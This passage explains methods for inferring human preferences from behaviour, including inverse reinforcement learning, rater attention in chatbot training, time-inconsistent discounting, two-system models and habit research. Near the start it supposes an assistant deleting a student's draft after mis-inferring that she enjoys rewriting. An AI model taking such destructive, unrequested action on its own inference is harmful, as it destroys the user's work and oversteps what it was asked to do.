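A modeller could instead accept that any planner will be somewhat wrong, but the error can matter a great deal. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes too late. The natural explanation is that she underestimated the work. A modeller who assumes that she overvalues immediate rewards might instead infer that she enjoys writing late at night. An assistant acting on that inference could delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

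Some errors do little harm. For instance, an analyst who assumes the wrong noise scale in the logit rule stretches or shrinks all the utilities but keeps their order. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the loss from such a mismatch grows with the square of its size, so halving the error cuts the loss to roughly a quarter. This result assumes that a reward function close to the true one would explain the behaviour under the assumed planner. It does not cover the Ben who dislikes tea, because his reward function is the opposite of the natural one.

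*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Skalse and Abate, shows exactly how far someone's behaviour can depart from each standard planner before a modeller draws the wrong conclusions about that person's reward function. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a much wider class of planners. These results show which errors are tolerable, but to rely on them, a modeller must assume that the real planner is within the tolerable range, and behaviour alone can't confirm that.

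People's mistakes can even help reveal their preferences if the modeller knows what form the mistakes take. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person turns away whichever reward is larger, so her choice does not show which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, but the modeller can learn from this choice only by assuming that the person is an optimist.

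Preferences are also hard to infer from someone who is still learning what to do. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people whose average shortfall from the best choices shrinks towards zero over time. This assumption alone lets an observer learn only which action they most prefer in each situation. If Ben eventually settled on tea, the observer would know that it was his favourite, but not how he ranked coffee against water. The paper adds stronger assumptions, such as the logit rule, to get guarantees about the full reward function.

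### When people miss what matters

Even people who plan well can choose badly if they miss something important. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies this in the comparisons that developers use to train chatbots. In Xing's model,

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × Δ,

where Δ is how much better A is on full consideration. The attention multiplier β is never negative, and η is a default pull, perhaps towards longer or more confident answers.

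Suppose there is no default pull and raters choose A 60% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.4. A may be only slightly better (Δ = 0.4, β = 1), or B may contain a serious error that few raters notice (Δ = 4, β = 0.1). The Bradley–Terry model rates the answers as nearly equal in both cases.

The Bradley–Terry model can rank answers wrongly even when most raters choose the better answer in every pair. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because C's faults are easier to notice next to B. The model must give each answer a single score. If raters see each pair equally often, B's large margin over C raises B's score above A's.

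Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate reward, attention and default pulls. For any rewards and attention levels, some set of default pulls reproduces the data exactly, much as a planner that ignores reward can reproduce any behaviour. If a developer assumes there are no default pulls, the majority's choice reveals which answer is better, though not by how much, because the attention level β can't be negative and so inattention can hide a preference but not reverse it. Xing also makes the normative assumption that the right standard is a rater's judgement after considering everything relevant under the developer's criterion.

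Response times may provide some of the missing information. Xing analysed 31,854 trials in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The time taken on a single trial revealed a little about the size of the difference, while the choice itself revealed almost nothing. To use response times in chatbot training, developers would have to assume that raters also slow down when two answers are nearly equal. They would still need another way to find hidden errors, because a rater who misses a false citation may choose as quickly as one who sees that one answer is clearly better.

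## Explaining temptation with one set of preferences or two

A rater who misses a false citation would probably change her verdict if someone pointed it out. The smoker's preferences, by contrast, are time-inconsistent. She decided in the morning not to smoke and lit up in the evening, though she knew what cigarettes do both times.

One kind of model gives the smoker a single set of preferences, with extra weight on whatever is close in time. Another kind gives her two sets of preferences and explains her behaviour as the outcome of a conflict between them. Both can account for the evening cigarette, but they can imply different things about what she wants and how an assistant could help.

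### How discounting reverses a plan

The standard economic model of how people value later rewards, exponential discounting, multiplies a reward by the same factor for each day of delay. With a factor of 0.9, $110 tomorrow is worth $99 today, so a person would rather have $100 now. She would also rather have $100 in 30 days than $110 in 31, and this preference never changes as the dates approach, because the $110 always comes one day later.

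Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how strongly the person discounts. If a person's k is 1 and d is measured in days, $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2, or $55, to her, so she takes $100 now instead. But $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31, or $3.23, and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32, or $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. She changes her mind on the 30th day, when she can have the $100 immediately.

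What she does also depends on whether she sees this coming. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone who is thinking of joining a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. With k at 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, which beats going home for 0. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. People with these rewards could plan in three ways:

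- **Naive:** she expects to stick to the plan, so she joins the gym and then goes home without exercising.
- **Sophisticated:** she foresees that she would go home, so she never joins.
- **Resolute:** she sticks to her first plan, so she joins and exercises.

An observer who saw only the sophisticated planner might conclude that she doesn't care about exercise, even though she has the same reward function as the woman who works out.

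### A walk to lunch

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) compare naive and sophisticated planners on a simple map of restaurants. Alice, the naive planner, takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian cafe, but it passes a doughnut shop and she goes in. Another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started, so she chose a poor route whether she wanted doughnuts or vegetables. Beth, the sophisticated planner, takes a longer route that avoids the shop and eats at the cafe.

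One utility function can explain both walks. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 and lunch at the cafe 14. The nearer doughnut shop is 3 minutes away. On the short route to the cafe, the second doughnut shop is 4 minutes away and the cafe is 6. With k at 1 and delays in minutes, lunch is worth 14/7 = 2 at the start, while a doughnut from the nearer shop is worth 6/4 = 1.5. Alice, who is naive, sets off for the cafe. When she reaches the second shop, a doughnut is worth 6, but lunch is two minutes away and worth 14/3, or about 4.7.

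Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated. She knows that on the short route she would end up with a doughnut after 4 minutes, which is worth only 1.2 to her at the start. Lunch at the cafe, by an 8-minute detour, is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, so she goes there. If the detour took 10 minutes, lunch would be worth only 1.27, and she would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop.

Evans and colleagues add noise to these choices with the logit rule, and they also allow for false beliefs. Suppose a noodle shop in the same area is closed. Beth may have set out for noodles without knowing this and then settled for the cafe, in which case she wasn't avoiding temptation.

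### Working back from the walk

An observer who sees only the walk has to infer the utilities, the discount strength k, the amount of noise, the person's beliefs and whether she is naive, sophisticated or not a discounter at all. Evans and colleagues infer all of these together with Bayes' rule:

P(explanation | walk) ∝ P(walk | explanation) × P(explanation).

An explanation here is one complete set of values for the unknowns. For each set in a grid, a program calculates how likely the observed walk would be if those values were correct, then multiplies by the set's prior probability, which is the same for every set within fixed limits. To find the probability that Alice prefers the cafe, it adds the results for the sets in which the cafe has the higher utility and divides by the total for all sets.

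The observer has to infer the unknowns together because what the walk implies about each one depends on the others. In the example with made-up numbers, a naive Alice with a k of 1 and no noise would take her route only if lunch were worth between 10.5 and 18. If it were worth less, she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the second one. With a k of 0.5, the range would be 9.6 to 12. The observer can't tell which range applies without knowing k, but in both cases lunch is worth more to her than a doughnut.

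The program can therefore infer that someone prefers the option she chooses less often. Evans and colleagues gave it three walks by the same person, two of which ended at the doughnut shop and one at the cafe. It estimated the probability that she preferred the cafe at 0.59, plus or minus 0.05. On her way to the cafe she had taken Beth's detour, which is hard to explain if she preferred doughnuts. A version of the model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. But 0.59 is not far above even odds, and it depends on the prior, rising if the modeller assumes from the start that people seldom act at random.

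In their first experiment on how people interpret the same walks, Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to rate several explanations for either Alice's walk or Beth's. The highest-rated explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. People gave lower ratings to a wish for variety or a simple liking for doughnuts or long walks. But the researchers had made these answers more likely by saying that the walker knew the area and by showing two earlier walks that suggested she preferred the cafe.

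In the second experiment they gave no such hints, and 71 people wrote their own explanations. Temptation came up less often than ignorance or ordinary preference. Some people thought Alice didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop, for example, or that she liked the second one better. The program also favoured these explanations over temptation, which fits the walk only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

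The third experiment used the three walks that had given 0.59. Of 50 people, 27 (54%) thought the walker preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with the program, but the result is too close to half to show that the group leaned either way.

Nobody could check these answers, because the walkers were imaginary and had no preferences beyond those the researchers gave them. Agreement with human judges suggests that the program's assumptions about people resemble the ones we make about each other. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard.

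### Why more walks might not help

The general impossibility result concerned an observer who doesn't know how a person plans. Skalse and Abate consider an observer who knows this exactly, including the person's discount function, and has unlimited data on her behaviour. They show that if she discounts hyperbolically, even this observer generally can't infer from her behaviour what would be best for her under exponential discounting, or with no discounting. They prove this for almost any setting in which each episode eventually ends.

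The gym example shows how this can happen. The table gives Skalse and Abate's rewards and a second set that would lead to the same behaviour.

| | Joining | Exercising | Later benefit | Total if she joins and exercises | Total if she joins and goes home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | −1 | −16 | 30 | 13 | −1 |
| Alternative rewards | 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

With either set, a naive planner with a k of 1 values joining at 1 more than going home straight away. Once she has joined, she values exercising at 1 less than going home. The logit rule therefore predicts the same choices with the same frequencies for both sets. But the undiscounted totals rank exercising and going home in opposite orders. With the first set, she would be much better off if something got her to exercise. With the second, she likes having a gym membership but is better off going home, so an assistant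 that booked her a personal trainer would be a nuisance.

An observer could rule out the second set by assuming that nobody enjoys joining a gym for its own sake. Evans and colleagues make a similar assumption when they assign the unknown utilities to the restaurants and not to the walk. This assumption seems reasonable for lunch but less safe for smoking, since some people enjoy the break as much as the cigarette.

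### Two reward functions and a cost of self-control

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, gives a person two reward functions. In the two-system model of social media feeds, system 1 could simply take over. Here, system 2 can always override system 1, but doing so has a cost. The person chooses the action a with the highest value of

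r₂(a) − ψ × (r₁(system 1's favourite) − r₁(a)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two reward functions and ψ is how hard she finds self-control. The second part is the control cost. It is zero if she does what system 1 favours, and it grows with how much reward system 1 misses out on.

Suppose a dieter has to choose between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. System 1 values the doughnut at 1 and the kale at 0. System 2 values the doughnut at −1 and the kale at 1. Choosing the doughnut has no control cost, so its overall value is −1. Choosing the kale has a control cost of ψ, so its overall value is 1 − ψ. She therefore chooses the kale when ψ is at most 2.

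If she orders today for tomorrow, both systems discount their rewards, system 1 more heavily. Suppose one day's delay multiplies rewards by 0.6 for system 1 and by 0.99 for system 2. The doughnut is then worth −0.99 and the kale 0.99 − 0.6ψ, so she orders the kale if ψ is at most 2 × 0.99/0.6, or 3.3. If she orders two days ahead, the limit on ψ rises to about 5.4.

| ψ | Snack now | Snack tomorrow | Snack in two days |
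|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kale | Kale | Kale |
| 3 | Doughnut | Kale | Kale |
| 5 | Doughnut | Doughnut | Kale |

A person with a ψ of 3 orders kale for tomorrow, but eats a doughnut if she can choose again the next day. Her behaviour looks like hyperbolic discounting, although each system discounts exponentially.

Peysakhovich also simulated a walk on a grid that contained a doughnut and a kale smoothie, with ψ at 5. System 1 alone would have headed for the doughnut, and system 2 alone would have taken the shortest path to the kale. The combined agent reached the kale by going around the doughnut, much as Beth did. The size of the detour depended on how the simulation calculated the control cost. In what Peysakhovich calls the naive version, system 1 always expects to get the doughnut from the next step onwards, so the agent incurs a new cost each time it turns away from the doughnut, and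 it keeps well clear. In the sophisticated version, system 1 correctly expects what the agent will do, and the agent passes one step from the doughnut. Evans and colleagues use "naive" and "sophisticated" differently, to describe what the whole person foresees. Peysakhovich adds that he doesn't mean people literally have two separate agents in their heads.

He then tried to recover the rewards from behaviour, using 50 noisy walks from every possible starting square. He fitted both versions of the two-system model and an ordinary model with one reward function.

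| Model fitted | Walks by the naive version | Walks by the sophisticated version |
|---|---|---|
| One reward function | Agent likes doughnuts | Agent likes doughnuts |
| Two systems, naive | Only system 1 likes doughnuts | Wrong, like the ordinary model |
| Two systems, sophisticated | Preferences in the right order | Only system 1 likes doughnuts |

The ordinary model went wrong because it had only one reward function. The agent ate the doughnut when she started close to it, and the model could explain this only if she liked doughnuts. An assistant that relied on this model would offer her a doughnut when system 2 would prefer that she had nothing. The naive two-system model made the same kind of mistake when the walks came from the sophisticated version, so having two reward functions didn't guarantee the right answer.

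The conditions were favourable because the simulated person had two reward functions, and Peysakhovich gave each model her true discount rates and plenty of data. The results show that the method can separate two sets of preferences when they exist, but they aren't evidence that people have two.

### Whose preference counts

Like Kleinberg and colleagues, Peysakhovich assumes that what is best for the person is whatever system 2 values most. If system 1's rewards counted more than twice as much as system 2's, the doughnut would be the better snack, but the agent would still take the same route.

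Peysakhovich argues that his model has the advantage of letting an analyst judge whether an intervention makes someone better off. With hyperbolic discounting, he argues, the analyst first has to decide which moment's point of view to adopt. That is true, but Evans and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that a person's preferences are her utilities before discounting. Both models therefore need a normative assumption, and neither assumption seems more demanding than the other.

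But the two assumptions have different consequences for the doughnut. Evans and colleagues correct only for the extra weight that Alice gives to what is near. The pleasure of eating a doughnut still counts in full, so the cafe is the better choice only if its benefits are greater. Peysakhovich disregards anything that only system 1 values, which may include most of that pleasure. Someone using his model could therefore advise against a treat that they would recommend if they used Evans and colleagues' model.

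The explanations also call for different kinds of help. Suppose an assistant has just watched Alice end up at the second doughnut shop.

| Explanation | What might help next time |
|---|---|
| She didn't know about the nearer shop | Show her a map |
| She prefers the second shop's doughnuts | Leave her alone |
| She has one set of preferences and is naive | Warn her, or suggest another route |
| She has two systems and finds self-control hard | Suggest another route |

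If Alice is naive, a warning could lead her to plan around the shop on her own, as Beth does. In the two-system model, the agent already takes the control cost into account, so she would learn nothing from a warning.

The models differ even more over someone who walks past the doughnut shop and eats at the cafe. If she has one set of preferences, she got what she wanted and needs no help, but if she has two, resisting the doughnut may have left her worse off. With a ψ of 1.5, the person on a diet chooses the kale, which is worth 1 to her when there is no doughnut within reach and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 when there is. Taking the doughnut away improves her position by 1.5, even though she eats the same snack.

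Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, applies this reasoning to smoking bans. Both kinds of model imply that a ban helps smokers who are trying to quit. If self-control takes effort, a ban may also help people who have already quit, by making it easier to stay smoke-free. A tax would do little for them because they aren't buying cigarettes. Likewise, an assistant that hid cigarettes from the smoker's shopping pages might still be helping her years after she stopped ordering them.

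### Paying to remove an option

If people dislike having to resist temptation, some should be willing to pay to avoid a temptation they expect to resist. Under standard time inconsistency, they would pay only if they expected to give in. Toussaert designed a laboratory experiment to tell these cases apart.

Participants did a dull task for money. The temptation was to give up some of their earnings to read a sensational story about something that had happened to another person in the room. Before the task, they ranked having no access to the story, having the choice to read it, and getting it for certain.

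| Ranking | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| No access and choice tie for first, story last | Not tempted |
| No access first, choice and story tie for last | Expects to give in |
| No access first, choice second, story last | Expects to resist, at a cost |

Between 23% and 36% of participants gave the ranking in the last row, depending on how strictly Toussaert classified them. Only 2.5% gave a ranking that fitted standard time inconsistency. A random draw then gave some participants the choice even though they had asked not to have it. Of those who expected to resist with effort, only one read the story, compared with over 20% of the other participants.

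The ranking alone doesn't show that someone faces a cost of self-control, because a person who thinks there is a 30% chance she will give in, and that otherwise she won't be tempted at all, would also put having the choice in the middle. Toussaert therefore asked people what they expected to do, and nearly all of those who seemed to face a cost of self-control said they would resist. Across the whole sample, people also did the task less well when the story was available, which suggests resisting it took some effort.

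*Information and Temptation* (2023) also finds costs of self-control. Almost half of the participants were tempted by information that they didn't want, but few of them made time-inconsistent choices. For the rest of those tempted, self-control had a substantial cost.

Both studies count against a model in which temptation matters only when people give in to it, but they don't show that two-system models are right about stronger temptations. If ψ is above 2 in the snack example, the person eats the doughnut whenever she can, so having the choice is worth −1 to her, the same as getting the doughnut for certain. She therefore ranks the options as in the middle row, as a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter would. This kind of data can thus distinguish the models only for people who sometimes resist, and the smoker resists much less often than Toussaert's participants did. Nor can it identify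 a naive planner, because she sees no reason to restrict her choices.

People also ask for restrictions for reasons other than temptation. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered contracts to people in a gym study with 1,248 participants. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often, and it is hard to see how both could protect the same person from the same temptation. Accepting a contract was also only weakly related to other measures of time inconsistency, and demand for the contracts fell when the researchers made people more aware of that inconsistency. Some people may have misunderstood the offers or felt they ought to say yes. An assistant shouldn't conclude that someone has a self-control problem just because she agrees to a restriction. It could at least check whether she would also agree to the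 opposite one.

Another approach is to study conflicts in which timing plays no part. Peysakhovich notes that a two-system model can also apply to risk, generosity and moral decisions. If someone's automatic and considered choices differ when all the results arrive at once, discounting can't explain the difference. The conflict would be evidence that she has two sets of preferences in that decision, but it wouldn't show that the same two explain why she smokes.

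### When either system can make the choice

Peysakhovich's agent weighs both systems in every decision. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, assume instead that one system or the other makes each decision. With probability α, system 2 is in control and takes the option with the highest utility. Otherwise, system 1 chooses at random in proportion to each option's attractiveness, w, which may depend on how familiar or eye-catching the option is. The probability of choosing option x is therefore

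P(x) = (1 − α) × w(x) / (sum of w over the menu) + α if x is the best option on the menu.

For any option that isn't the best on the menu, the last term is zero.

The best option can be the one that people choose least. Masatlioglu and Vu give an example with four options, which could be snacks. System 2 ranks kale first, then yoghurt, crisps and a doughnut, and is in control 20% of the time. System 1 finds yoghurt, crisps and the doughnut equally attractive, and kale only a third as attractive as each of them.

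| Menu | Kale | Yoghurt | Crisps | Doughnut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kale or yoghurt | 40% | 60% | – | – |
| Yoghurt or crisps | – | 60% | 40% | – |
| Kale, yoghurt or crisps | 31.4% | 34.3% | 34.3% | – |
| All four | 28% | 24% | 24% | 24% |

Kale is the least popular snack on every menu of two or three snacks that includes it, but the most popular on the menu of four. An analyst who went by popularity on the smaller menus would rank it last.

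An analyst can recover system 2's full ranking from how people's choices change when the menu grows. If system 1 made every choice, adding crisps to a menu of kale and yoghurt would take customers from both in proportion, and the ratio of kale to yoghurt would stay the same. But system 2 still chooses kale, so the ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.92. Adding kale to a menu of yoghurt and crisps lowers the ratio of yoghurt to crisps from 1.5 to 1, because system 2 switches from yoghurt to kale. From these changes, the analyst can infer that system 2 ranks kale above yoghurt and yoghurt above crisps.

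When kale is available, people choose yoghurt and crisps equally often, and system 1 makes all of those choices, so it must find the two equally attractive. If system 1 made every choice between yoghurt and crisps, people would choose crisps half the time. They choose crisps only 40% of the time, so system 1 must make 80% of the decisions, which means α is 0.2.

Masatlioglu and Vu prove that choices from every pair and every trio of options are enough to identify system 2's ranking, α and the relative attractiveness of each option. The proof assumes that the model is correct and that α is the same for every menu. The second assumption is doubtful, because people may deliberate less when a menu is long or the options are hard to compare. If α can change from menu to menu, the same choices may fit contradictory rankings. Suppose someone picks A over B three times out of four, and likewise B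 over C and C over A, but picks each option equally often when all three are available. At least three rankings fit these choices, each with a different option at the top.

The analyst can still recover the ranking by assuming that both systems rank the options in the same order, in which case people choose better options more often. But this assumption rules out temptation by anything that system 2 ranks lower, so it doesn't help with the smoker. Masatlioglu and Vu show that knowing in advance which option is best overall is also enough to recover the ranking, although the attractiveness weights and the values of α may remain uncertain. A developer could tell the assistant that not smoking is best, but the assistant was supposed to work that out itself.

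Masatlioglu and Vu also fitted the model to an older experiment in which 88 people chose between sums of money at different dates. The options were 7 Dutch guilders in one week, 8 in two weeks, 9 in four weeks and 10 in seven weeks. The model fitted the choices much better than the ordinary logit rule, with an adjusted R² of 0.95 against 0.45. (An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.)

System 2 was estimated to be in control 62.5% of the time and to prefer the earliest payment, while system 1 was drawn most strongly to the largest and latest one. This is surprising because system 1 is the impatient one in Peysakhovich's model. Masatlioglu and Vu had chosen system 2's ranking in advance, partly because it was the most common pattern among the participants. The experiment offered only pairs of options, and their method needs choices from trios to identify the ranking. The experiment also pooled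 everyone's answers, so the 62.5% may partly reflect differences between people rather than conflict within each person.

Even with ideal data, we can recover from the model only a ranking that the person sometimes follows exactly and an attraction that governs her other choices. We can't tell whether the ranking is her considered view. Masatlioglu and Vu note that the same formula could describe someone who follows an outside recommendation with probability α and otherwise picks whatever attracts her. It could also describe a smoker who always picks the cigarette when her craving is in control, and otherwise acts on better intentions that vary with her mood. In that case, the craving would be system 2 in the model.

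## Habits, reflexes and goals as separate sources of preference

Masatlioglu and Vu infer the systems behind people's choices from the choices themselves. Neuroscientists who study learning start with the systems, which they distinguish by how each comes to value something. They usually describe three: reflexes, habits and goal-directed choice. *Neuroscientific Model of Motivational Process* attributes one well-known version of this division to Antonio Rangel and colleagues. Nathaniel Daw and Peter Dayan worked out much of the mathematics.

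A reflex ties a response to a cue. Animals move towards food and away from pain without working out whether moving will help. They can learn which cues predict food, as *Conditioned associations and economic decision biases* explains, but the responses are innate. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Human’s Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012) quotes Dayan on an experiment in which animals approached food even though it receded when they did so and would have come within reach if they had backed away.

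A habit stores a value for an action, based on how well that action has turned out before, but doesn't record what the outcome was. Goal-directed choice predicts the outcome of each available action and works out what that outcome is worth now. This takes much more computation, and *Models of morality* notes that it can become unmanageable when each step leads to many possible next steps. Researchers call goal-directed choice "model-based" because it uses a model of the world, and habits "model-free".

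### A value that outlasts its reason

Suppose a commuter buys a newspaper every morning for the crossword. Her habit has stored a value of 0.8 for buying it. Walking past the kiosk is worth 0.5, because she saves the money and a few minutes. One day the paper announces that it has dropped the crossword, which makes it worthless to her. Her goal-directed value for buying it falls to 0 as soon as she reads the news, but her habit changes only when she buys the paper and is disappointed:

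new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value).

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 0, each purchase cuts the stored value by a tenth.

| Papers bought since the change | Habit's value | Goal-directed value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0 |

If habit alone determined her choices, she would buy five more papers before its value fell below 0.5. An observer who inferred her preferences from these purchases would conclude that she still liked the paper and then gradually stopped liking it. If asked on the second morning, she would say that she didn't want it at all. Temptation doesn't explain the purchases either, since nothing about the paper tempts her any more. *Developmental Changes in Learning* describes the same delay in someone who has eaten far too much chocolate cake. A purely model-free learner would have to be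 disappointed by chocolate ice cream several times before its stored value reflected the change.

### Testing for habits by spoiling the reward

The standard laboratory test for distinguishing habits from goal-directed behaviour is outcome devaluation. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. If the rat presses as much as before, the pressing had become a habit, whereas a drop in pressing shows that it was goal-directed. Many experiments have produced habits in rats by training them for longer, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people.

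In an earlier, successful experiment, Tricomi and colleagues trained people for either one or three days to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing for it. Three later studies failed to repeat the result. In two of them, most people kept pressing however long they had trained, and the researchers concluded that one day had been enough to form a habit.

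In *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026), Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the food. Participants knew they wouldn't have to eat it immediately, so they could have been saving it for later, or pressing because they were bored. The researchers therefore used money, and devalued one of two outcomes by turning it from a gain into a loss. Among 107 people, three days of training produced no more habitual pressing than one day. A cluster analysis put 71 people in a group that clearly adjusted to the loss and 36 in a group that adjusted less. The second group also rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the first group did, which suggests that some of them had misunderstood the instructions. In the data from the two earlier studies, people also changed their behaviour less when the food had lost less of its appeal.

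Researchers count a key press as a habit only if the person no longer wants the outcome it produces, which they check mainly by asking the person to rate that outcome. The test therefore depends on a stated preference. If the ratings suggest that the person no longer wants the outcome when they still do, an ordinary choice will look like a habit.

Better evidence for habits in people comes from a phone game that participants could open whenever they liked. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, had them search for gold worth real money. Some participants learned on the third day, and others on the tenth, that their warehouse was full, so opening the app for the rest of the day would only lose them gold. In the researchers' statistical model, visits fell by about 88% after the short training and by 72% to 77% after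 the long training. People with longer training thus made more pointless visits, as the theory predicts. But an index of how far each individual had adapted showed no difference between short and long training, and even after long training, people dropped most of their visits.

Researchers have also tried changing the rules so that the action prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) state their result in the title, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. In these experiments, people who knew that an action had become pointless mostly stopped doing it, so an assistant should be slow to dismiss a repeated purchase as mere habit.

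### Separating habits from planning in two steps

Devaluation tests check for a habit at a single moment. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, looked for both habits and planning in the same series of choices. Seventeen people completed 201 trials each. On each trial they first picked one of two symbols, here called left and right. Left usually led to a pink screen and right to a blue one, but each led to the other screen 30% of the time. On either screen they then picked between two more symbols, which paid out money with slowly changing probabilities.

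Suppose someone picks left, lands on the blue screen against the odds, and wins. The win raises the stored value of left, so a habit would lead her to pick left again. But if she plans, she will notice that blue has become more attractive and that right is more likely to lead there. If the win raises her estimate of the blue screen's value by 0.2, right gains 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14, while left gains only 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06, so she should switch to right.

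People's choices showed both patterns. They were more likely to repeat a first choice that had led to a win, but the effect depended on whether they had reached the screen by the usual route. In a model that combined the two kinds of value, the median weights were 61% for stored values and 39% for planned ones. With those weights, the commuter would value her newspaper at 0.61 × 0.8, or 0.49, on the first morning without a crossword. Walking past is worth 0.5, so under the logit choice rule she would buy the paper about half the time.

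The researchers also scanned participants' brains and measured a signal in the ventral striatum that tracks the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected. Neuroscientists had mostly attributed this signal to model-free learning. Daw and colleagues found that it also reflected values computed by planning, and more strongly in people whose choices relied more on planning. They concluded that the two kinds of learning may be less separate than most theories assumed. They raise the possibility that planning helps to train habits. If so, the commuter's habit would reflect her own earlier decisions, and it would be odd to call it a rival to her judgement.

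Later work casts doubt on whether the task measures habits. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, gave people more detailed instructions and found that they relied mainly on planning. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* suggests that earlier participants may have looked partly habitual because some were planning with a mistaken idea of how the task worked. A larger repetition of the experiment did not find that people relied on planning alone, so some of the apparent habit may be real. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, used simulations to show that the opposite mistake is also possible, since model-free strategies can look like planning in some versions of the task.

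Habits and planning do not correspond neatly to system 1 and system 2, because planning, which is supposed to be slow and effortful, can become automatic with practice. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) found that people who had practised the two-step task could plan just as well while doing something else.

The smoker's orders may come from planning rather than habit. A smoker may, for example, carefully plan a trip to a late-night shop. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025), people with severe alcohol use disorder relied on planning in the two-step task about as much as people with a mild form. Daw and colleagues mention a different theory, that compulsive drug use comes from habits taking over.

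### A utility function hidden in one part

Human choices as a whole don't fit a utility function, which is a problem for people trying to work out what humans value. Muehlhauser, who then ran an AI safety organisation, suggested that the three-part account might solve it. If three systems contribute to each choice, perhaps only the habits and reflexes cause the mismatch, and the goal-directed system contains something like a utility function that people's choices would reveal if that system were in control. He thought that, on reflection, he might accept the goal-directed system's preferences as his values and reject the others as products of approximations that save computation. An AI could then work from the goal-directed system when estimating what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

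This is appealing for the newspaper, since the commuter would gladly lose the habit. But the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was suspicious of the answer because it would make the problem so much easier. He imagined someone discovering too late that love and friendship had been in the other two systems. For example, a man might phone his sister every Sunday without thinking about it. If he estimated how much tonight's call would achieve, the estimate might be very low, but it would be rash to conclude that he doesn't value the calls.

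A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay suggested that this could happen because evolution selected brains for the behaviour that all the systems produced together, so each system's values didn't have to be right on their own. If friendship ought to be worth 20, the goal-directed system could value it at only 5 without any harm, as long as habits and reflexes always supplied the other 15. An AI that extracted the goal-directed system's values would then value friendship at 5 instead of 20.

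Other commenters asked where the goal-directed system gets its values. It can predict that a road leads to a bakery that sells warm bread, but something still has to make warm bread worth having. If that comes from innate responses to food, discarding the reflexes would also discard the source of the values. One reader also worried about the difference between wanting and liking. If people get much of their enjoyment from things they do on impulse, they might not enjoy a world built to their plans, even though they had wanted it.

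A more basic difficulty is that a way of choosing is not the same thing as a goal. Dayan points out that the three systems could disagree even if they all served a single utility function. The commuter's habit and her plan both served her liking for crosswords, but the habit was out of date. Here an assistant can ignore the habit without rejecting anything she values. The man's Sunday calls may be different, and nothing in the brain marks which habits are old mistakes and which contain something the planner left out. Muehlhauser himself called the result "extremely weak and preliminary" and changed "would" to "might" in his claim about which values he'd accept.

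### Beliefs that work as goals

Muehlhauser's suggestion assumes that at least one part of the mind keeps its goals separate from its beliefs. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, doubts this. His *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018) starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. According to a further theory, active inference, the brain uses the same mechanism to act. If a woman predicts she will be holding a cup of tea and finds she isn't, she can remove the error by changing the prediction or by picking up the cup.

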